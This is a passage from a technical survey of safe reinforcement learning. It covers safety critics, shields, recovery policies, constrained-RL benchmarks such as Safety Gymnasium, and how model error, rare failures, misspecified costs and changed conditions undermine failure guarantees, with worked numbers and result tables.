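The critic's risk estimates are least reliable for actions that rarely appear in the data. A policy that seeks rewarding actions with low estimated risk will tend to find those whose risk the critic underestimates. Conservative safety critics counteract this by raising the estimates for actions the policy favours but the data rarely contains. The penalties in DOPE serve the same purpose, but DOPE can calculate them from the number of visits to each state. With a network, the designer must choose how far to raise the estimates. The agent takes unknown risks if they are too low and never tries anything new if they are too high.

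### Recovery and reset policies

A recovery policy is a second policy whose only objective is to avoid failure. It takes over when the task policy proposes an action whose risk, as estimated by the critic, is too high. The critic should estimate the risk of taking that action and then following the recovery policy. Otherwise, its risk estimate for a narrow road will reflect how badly the task policy would drive on it. The recovery policy also has to take over early enough to prevent failure. For example, no recovery policy can prevent a crash if a car is 3 metres from a wall and needs 5 metres to stop.

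A reset policy returns the agent to its starting state, so that training can continue without a person carrying the robot back. A critic estimates whether the reset policy would succeed, and the agent turns back if the estimate is too low. This is a learned version of Moldovan and Abbeel's return policy. The designer has to specify the starting states but doesn't have to list the traps. However, a critic with no prior data on craters can learn that they are inescapable only after the robot has failed to get out of one. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover could avoid this because it started with a prior belief about slopes.

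### Shields and learned safety margins

A shield checks each proposed action against a model of the environment and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. If the model and the list of unsafe states are correct, the shield can prevent violations from the start of training. Wagner and colleagues note that shields typically need an accurate model and can require a lot of computation.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with safety filters. A filter that steps in only near the boundary of the safe region can make the robot jerk back and forth if the task policy keeps proposing actions that would cross it. The filter may also turn several different proposed actions into the same one, which can make it harder for the policy to learn from the result.

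Some methods train one policy for both safety and reward. The designer supplies a safety margin g(s), such as the distance to the nearest wall, which is negative in failure states. With no discounting or randomness, the safety value of a state is the smallest margin the agent will have from then on. A car 3 metres from a wall therefore has a negative safety value if it can't brake in time. The learning rule caps future reward at the safety value, so a large reward can't make up for a collision.

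In a finite MDP, the method converges to the best policy that always stays safe if training starts close enough to a safe solution and the margin is scaled up enough. In one example, with γ = 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and a minimum safety value of 0.1, the designer would have to multiply the margin by about 1,010. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that such scaling can make training unstable, and that the safety proof no longer holds when a neural network replaces the table of values. The method also requires a continuous margin and full knowledge of the current state.

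In each of 11 simulated tasks, an opponent tried to push the robot into failure. The new method's final policies had an average cost of at most 0.03 on every task, measured over 1,500 episodes per task. PPO-Lagrangian, with a cost limit of zero, averaged 153 on one task. A safety filter also kept average costs low, at 0.35 or less, but earned less reward than the new method on 10 of the 11 tasks.

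### Learning from a fixed set of records

A learner can also avoid violations during training by not acting in the environment. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train policies on a fixed set of past runs, so any risk in collecting the data has already been taken. Their network learns to predict actions from a target reward and a target cost. The designer can then set a lower target cost without retraining the network.

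The network may not achieve the reward and cost that the designer specifies. If a fraction p of the recorded runs achieved both targets, the bound on the difference between target and result grows roughly as 1/p when p is small. Asking for high reward and low cost is therefore unreliable when few recorded runs achieved both. Bai, Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a Lagrangian penalty and giving more weight to runs that combined high reward with low cost.

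### Safety Gym

Researchers use benchmarks to compare these methods on the same tasks. The best-known one began with OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). The accompanying paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for safe exploration. According to Packt Hub, the suite had 18 environments, plus 9 for checking task performance separately from safety. Simulated robots carry out tasks such as reaching a goal, and incur a cost for unsafe actions such as running into clutter.

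The original Safety Gym tests compared PPO, TRPO, their Lagrangian versions and CPO. Neurohive's *OpenAI Releases Safety Gym for Reinforcement Learning* reports that these methods easily solved the simplest environments but could not solve the hardest. Stooke and colleagues add that the simple Lagrangian methods did at least as well as CPO, even though CPO has a stronger theoretical basis.

Researchers now mostly use Safety Gymnasium, an extended version of Safety Gym. Its usual cost limit is 25 per episode, and many of its violations do not end the run. Results on such tasks show how well a method controls frequent, recoverable violations, but they are weaker evidence of how well it prevents a crash that happens once in 10,000 runs and destroys the machine.

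### Final policies in 2026

Liu and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. They ran 500 test episodes per method and task after training:

| Method | Tasks with an average cost above 25 | Highest average cost |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 4 of 8 | 195 |
| SAC with PID | 3 of 8 | 34 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 3 of 8 | 73 |
| TD3 with PID | 2 of 8 | 32 |
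| CVPO | 1 of 8 | 25.1 |
| CPO | 6 of 8 | 61 |
| CUP | 2 of 8 | 119 |
| SAC-SGPC | 0 of 8 | 14 |
| TD3-SGPC | 0 of 8 | 16 |

PID control avoided the worst results here, but it did not reliably meet the limit. CPO and CUP might have done better with more training, since they were still improving on several tasks.

Liu and colleagues developed the two SGPC methods. When the cost critic predicts that an action will lead to a cost above the limit, the algorithm samples similar actions, picks one that lowers the predicted violation without changing the action much, and trains the policy towards it. This extra training term has its own multiplier, which does not fall when the policy becomes safe, so the policy is less likely to drift back over the limit.

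The correction applies only during training updates and never blocks an action the agent is about to take. Its results also depend on the critic, whose predictions can be systematically too high or too low. Liu and colleagues adjust for this using the average cost in recent runs, but they describe the adjustment as a heuristic.

### Violations during training

Safety Gym's stated purpose was to measure whether agents respect constraints while they learn, but a low cost in final tests doesn't show this.

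Sootla and colleagues measured costs during training on a task in which a simulated car has to reach a goal:

| Method | Average cost | 90% of runs cost at most | 99% of runs cost at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté RL | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

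PID control had a lower average cost than the ordinary Lagrangian method but a higher cost in the worst 1% of runs. Sauté RL, which adds the remaining budget to the state, did best on all three measures. Its average cost was still above zero, so some runs incurred a cost.

### SB-TRPO and the goal of zero violations

Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero, which causes problems for the older methods. The measured cost can then never be below the limit, so λ in a Lagrangian method can only rise. If λ starts too low, the agent remains unsafe, and if it starts too high, the agent stays permanently overcautious.

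CPO can instead get stuck avoiding a risky area where it could learn to act safely. Suppose a rover sometimes falls off a ledge where the best samples are. The quickest way to reduce falls is to stop going there, so a recovery step trains the rover to avoid the ledge. To collect the samples safely, the rover would have to learn to drive carefully on the ledge. Until it does, every extra visit adds risk, so CPO never increases the number of visits. Wagner and colleagues construct a small MDP in which CPO gets stuck in this way.

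The SB-TRPO algorithm calculates two steps inside the trust region, one that increases the reward as much as possible and one that reduces the cost as much as possible. It then mixes them, using as much of the reward step as it can while still achieving a fixed share of the largest available cost reduction (75% in the main tests). For example, if the cost step would lower the cost by 2 and the reward step would raise it by 1, the mixture has to lower the cost by 1.5, so it is 83% cost step and 17% reward step. With exact gradients and small enough updates, the cost falls whenever any step can reduce it, and the reward doesn't fall as long as the cost step doesn't lower it.

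On the harder of two tasks in which a simple robot has to reach a goal or push an object, the differences were large. These are the results for the goal task, over the last 50 episodes of training:

| Method | Reward | Average cost | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9 | 86% |
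| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |

SB-TRPO offers a useful compromise between reward and safety, but it still violated the constraint in about a third of these episodes. Across all seven tasks, between 66% and 100% of its episodes had no violation. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit for the other methods to 15, those methods became much less safe on the easier tasks and earned little more reward.

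Average cost was also a poor predictor of the failure rate in these results. PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 22 on one driving task and 2.9 on a hopping task, but it violated the constraint in 14% of the driving episodes and 42% of the hopping episodes. If a single violation would destroy the machine, the hopping policy is the more dangerous of the two.

Wagner and colleagues do not address safety during training. They assume the agent learns in a simulator or another controlled setting where violations do no harm, and they recommend additional safeguards when the trained policy is deployed. They attribute some of the remaining violations to problems that affect all the methods, particularly noisy estimates and the small number of steps that provide information about danger.

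## How errors in a learned model affect the failure guarantee

A policy can meet its failure limit in a learned model or simulator and still exceed that limit in the real world. The model's transition probabilities may be slightly wrong, the data may contain too few failures, the cost function may leave out some catastrophes, or conditions may change after training.

### How small errors accumulate

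Suppose that for every state and action, the model misplaces at most a fraction ε of the next-state probability. Now imagine running the same policy in the model and in the real environment side by side, using the same random numbers wherever possible. As long as both runs are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. They are therefore still together after H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. One run can fail without the other only after they separate, so their failure probabilities over H steps differ by at most

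1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ Hε

With an error of 0.001 per step over 1,000 steps, Hε is 1. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so this bound rules nothing out. The sharper expression on the left gives 63%, which is hardly more useful, but no better bound exists without further assumptions. A model that omits a 0.001 chance of failure at every step reaches this sharper bound, because it predicts a failure probability of zero when the true one is 63%.

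Lobel and Parr (2024) prove the corresponding result for discounted rewards in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, and their worst case is also a small probability of entering an absorbing state. In the classic version of the lemma, the error bound grows with the square of the effective horizon (*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). With γ = 0.999, ε = 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible value is 1,000. The classic bound on the error is then 999, and Lobel and Parr's is 500.

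To predict the failure probability over 1,000 steps to within one percentage point, a designer would need a per-step error of about 0.00001. Confirming that one action in one state has a failure risk below that level takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. For a map of 5,000 squares with four moves each, that comes to 6 billion trials, unless one measurement gives information about many squares.

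However, model errors affect the predicted failure probability only in states the policy visits. A tighter bound multiplies the error for each action in each state by the expected number of times the policy takes that action there, then adds up the results. If a rover spends 990 steps on ground it knows exactly and 10 steps on ground with an error of 0.001, the predicted failure probability is off by at most 1%. A low average error on past data therefore does little to guarantee an accurate prediction if the new policy visits states that the data barely covers.

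### Why planners find the errors

A planner that compares many policies tends to pick one whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose a rover can choose among 20 routes, each with a true failure risk of 5%, and the designer has simulated each route 20 times. Each route has a 36% chance of showing no failures, so about seven routes will appear to have no risk. A planner with a 1% risk limit will almost certainly find a route it accepts. The risk estimates are right on average across all the routes, but the estimate for the chosen route is 0% when its true risk is 5%.

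*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in neural-network training. If each action's estimated cost contains random noise that averages zero, the lowest estimate is on average below the lowest true cost. The critic then uses these low estimates to calculate the cost of earlier states, so the error spreads. In the paper's experiments, the cost critics of both CPO and the PID-Lagrangian method were checked during training, and their estimates were consistently below the average cost over 1,000 episodes.

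This kind of bias does more harm in cost estimates than in reward estimates. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) notes that errors in estimated reward do not matter as long as the actions stay in the right order. For example, if every reward estimate is 10 too high, the same action still ranks first. But the agent compares estimated cost with a fixed limit, so an estimate that is too low can make an unsafe policy look acceptable.

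Adding a safety margin based on the model's typical error is not enough to preserve the failure guarantee. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies one-off decisions, such as a pipe design that must keep a water network above a minimum pressure. In its experiments, a margin that covered the model's error for about 90% of random inputs covered it for as few as 17% of the decisions an optimiser chose.

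They also prove that the two percentages need not be related at all. Suppose a decision consists of two numbers u and v between 0 and 1, whose sum must not exceed 1. The learned constraint ignores u and requires only that v be at most 1. A margin of 0.9 tightens this to v ≤ 0.1, which ensures that the real constraint holds for the 90% of random points where u is at most 0.9. But an optimiser that maximises both numbers returns u = 1 and v = 0.1, which breaks the real constraint. With a margin of 0.99, it would return u = 1 and v = 0.01, which also breaks it.

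Their remedy is to sample the decisions the optimiser returns, check them against the real constraint, and set the margin accordingly. For a failure limit, this means testing finished policies instead of relying on the model's average accuracy. That requires an accurate simulator or many real runs.

### Robust and pessimistic models

A robust MDP replaces the single model with an uncertainty set, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. The policy must meet the failure limit under every model in the set. If the real environment is in the set, the policy meets the limit there too, regardless of how the planner found it.

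Planning for the worst case reduces reward. Suppose the data show only that each fast step of the two-speed machine has between a 3% and a 7% chance of breaking it. A 10% limit on the chance of ever failing then rules out two fast steps, because their worst-case risk is 13.5%. If the true risk is 5% per step, restricting the machine to one fast step reduces its value from 11.02 to 10.55.

A set of possible models that allows for unknown dangers can rule out every policy. If any step might have a 0.001 chance of breaking the machine, the worst-case risk over 1,000 steps is 63% even for a policy that always runs slow, so no policy meets a 10% limit. The planner in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) avoids this problem by varying only the probabilities of outcomes that have nonzero probability in the original model. Other outcomes stay impossible,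 so the planner doesn't protect against a failure that the model leaves out. The paper's tests of model error also use a set chosen to be large enough to contain the true model, but nobody can be sure of choosing such a set in an unfamiliar environment.

Robust planning is also harder to do exactly. The guarantee for the algorithm in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* allows the final policy to violate the limit by an amount that grows with the size of the uncertainty set. More training does not remove this error.

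Many robotics teams instead use domain randomisation, which trains one policy across many versions of a simulator with different friction, weights or delays. The usual constraint then limits the average cost over all versions. Like Moldovan and Abbeel's safety level, this average can look acceptable even if the policy is certain to fail in one version.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term for the mismatch between simulator and reality in the situations the policy visits. Measuring that mismatch requires real data, so the method estimates it from how much the next-state predictions of several versions of the simulator differ, and adds a multiple of this difference to the cost as a penalty. The safety proof requires the penalty to be at least as large as the effect of the real mismatch. If every version leaves out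 soft sand, their predictions for sandy ground are similar and the penalty there is too small. The penalty can also keep the agent away from places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

Pessimism can become extreme when a proof covers long runs. The method of Vignola and colleagues tightens the cost limit by a margin that grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a run has 100 steps, the system has 10 state variables with random noise of 0.01, each step costs at most 1, and the known safe policies stay 0.05 below the limit. The margin then fits within that 0.05 gap only if at least one of the sampled models matches the real dynamics to within about 0.000000016.

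### Failures too rare to measure

A designer can avoid relying on the model by testing the finished policy in the real world. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean runs the designer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Each failure during the test raises the number of runs required:

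| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Completing 30,000 runs without breaks takes 83 hours if each run lasts 10 seconds, as in the drone tests of Mestres and colleagues, and 3.4 years for a delivery robot with hour-long rounds.

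A policy also has to be much safer than the target to pass reliably. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

The calculation applies to one fixed policy under fixed conditions. If training continues, the designer has to start counting again. If the designer tests 100 policies that all fail once in 10,000 runs, about five will pass by luck. If all the runs are on firm soil, they provide no evidence about loose soil.

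### Importance sampling, simulated failures and near misses

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs needed by simulating rare dangers more often than they occur, then correcting the estimate. Suppose a drone can crash only in a gust that occurs in 1 in 10,000 flights. The designer simulates 1,000 flights, half of them with a gust, and 50 crash. Since gusts were 5,000 times as common as in reality, each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimated crash rate is therefore 0.01 per 1,000 flights, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need about 5 million flights to produce 50 crashes.

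The method requires the designer to know how common gusts are. If gusts are ten times as common as assumed, crashes are also ten times as common as estimated. When the designer changes the probabilities at many steps, the corrections are multiplied together, and a few runs with very large weights can dominate the estimate.

Simulated failures can provide examples for training a safety critic, but 30,000 simulated runs without a failure establish only the failure rate in the simulator. The real rate can exceed it by as much as the accumulated model error, and a simulator cannot produce kinds of failure that its designers left out.

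Near misses are more common than failures, so a cost that rises as the agent approaches danger gives the learner more examples to learn from. Mestres and colleagues trained their robots with such a cost. Gao and colleagues store the unsafe states the agent has recently visited and add a cost to states that resemble them. The extra cost increases when the critic's estimates are too low and decreases when they are too high. In their experiments, this greatly reduced violations while keeping performance comparable to that of other methods.

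However, near misses do not make it much easier to prove that failures are rare. Suppose 1% of runs include a near miss, and the designer wants to show that fewer than 1 in 100 near misses end in failure. That takes 300 near misses without a failure, and therefore 30,000 runs, the same number as before. The designer can save runs only with extra knowledge, such as a reliable physical model of how a skid turns into a crash. Some failures, such as a part suddenly breaking because of a hidden crack, may have no near misses.

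### Catastrophes the cost function leaves out

A constraint limits only the costs that the designer has specified. If the cost function assigns zero cost to a catastrophic state, a policy can have an expected cost of zero and still be certain to end in that state. More data and larger uncertainty sets do not help, because they address errors about where actions lead, and this error is in the cost function. The proof by As and colleagues, for example, assumes that the simulator and the real world have the same cost function.

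A stricter limit can increase the danger. Suppose a robot can take a fast road with a 2% chance of a collision, or a slower one with a 10% chance of spilling chemicals into a river. The designer assigned a cost to collisions but not to spills. With no limit, the robot takes the fast road. With a 1% limit on the chance of a collision, it takes the slower road, and the chance of a catastrophe rises from 2% to 10%.

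When people or a classifier label failures, the effect of labeling mistakes depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. If the labels miss 5% of failures at random, a measured failure rate of 1% means a true rate of about 1.05%. If they instead miss every failure of one kind, and that kind made up 5% of failures under the old policy, the error is equally small at first. But training then removes the labeled failures, and the new policy's remaining failures may all be of the kind that the labels miss.

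False alarms are less dangerous than missed failures, but they can hide real failures. If 1% of safe runs are mislabeled as failures, even a policy that never fails has a measured failure rate of 1%. A designer who raises the limit to 2% to make the problem solvable also allows a true failure rate of about 1%.

A cost can also be only a rough substitute for the harm. In the diabetes simulator from *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026), the cost combines the predicted risk from high or low blood glucose with penalties for intervening too often. The paper found that the total cost rises with a standard clinical measure of risk, so it is a reasonable training signal. But a policy could in principle reduce its cost by intervening less while the patient's glucose got worse. The paper therefore judged the final policies by clinical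 measures instead.

### When conditions change after training

Even an accurate model describes only the conditions it was built under. In a small grid world from *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization*, every move works as intended during training, but the agent sometimes slips during the test. A standard constrained method learns the shortest path, which runs close to the obstacles and can break the limit when the agent slips. The robust method learns a longer path that stays safe even in the worst case.

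As and colleagues trained policies only in simulation, then tested them on a real remote-controlled race car and a real four-legged robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines. Those trained with the uncertainty penalty stayed within the limit on both. The penalty did not reduce performance much, and the car performed better with it because the more cautious policy drove more slowly and did not overshoot its target.

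On the four-legged robot, an earlier robust method with its default settings completed only 12% of its trials and fell in the rest, while the new method completed all of its trials. These differences are too large to be luck, so the results show that the penalty helps. But the experiments used only five trials per policy for the car and ten for the robot, which is too few to show that failures are rare, since even ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

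Kwon and colleagues tested eight safe learning algorithms on simulated patients. They trained each policy on one patient and then tested it on nine others, whose bodies responded differently to insulin. The aim was to keep blood glucose within the target range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5:

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
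|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87% | 77% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89% | 78% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88% | 75% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 85% | 75% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85% | 75% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83% | 74% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 83% | 74% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 37% | 39% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patient but missed both on the new patients. PCPO performed badly throughout. Training on a single patient is a severe test, chosen because data on individual patients are often scarce. Training on a more varied group might have narrowed the gap.

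They then added a shield that forecasts each patient's glucose and makes the policy less likely to choose actions with dangerous forecasts. For patients with type 2 diabetes who used an insulin pump, this raised the time in range from 79% to 93% for PPO-Lagrangian and from 82% to 95% for CPO. The gains were generally smaller for the other groups. In type 2 patients without a pump, the shield made glucose levels more variable under three of the algorithms. A simpler shield with fixed rules often worsened the results, because its large insulin doses pushed glucose too low and the food it then recommended pushed glucose up again.

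The shield's guarantee depends on how accurate its forecasts are. If they overestimate glucose by at most 10 mg/dL with probability 95%, any action whose forecast stays above 80 will keep the patient above the danger level of 70 with probability at least 95%. The guarantee covers one forecast period at a time, so the risk can build up over a week. The shield also only discourages dangerous actions, so the policy may still choose one. The forecasts can also fail when conditions change, for example if the patient eats a meal without reporting it.
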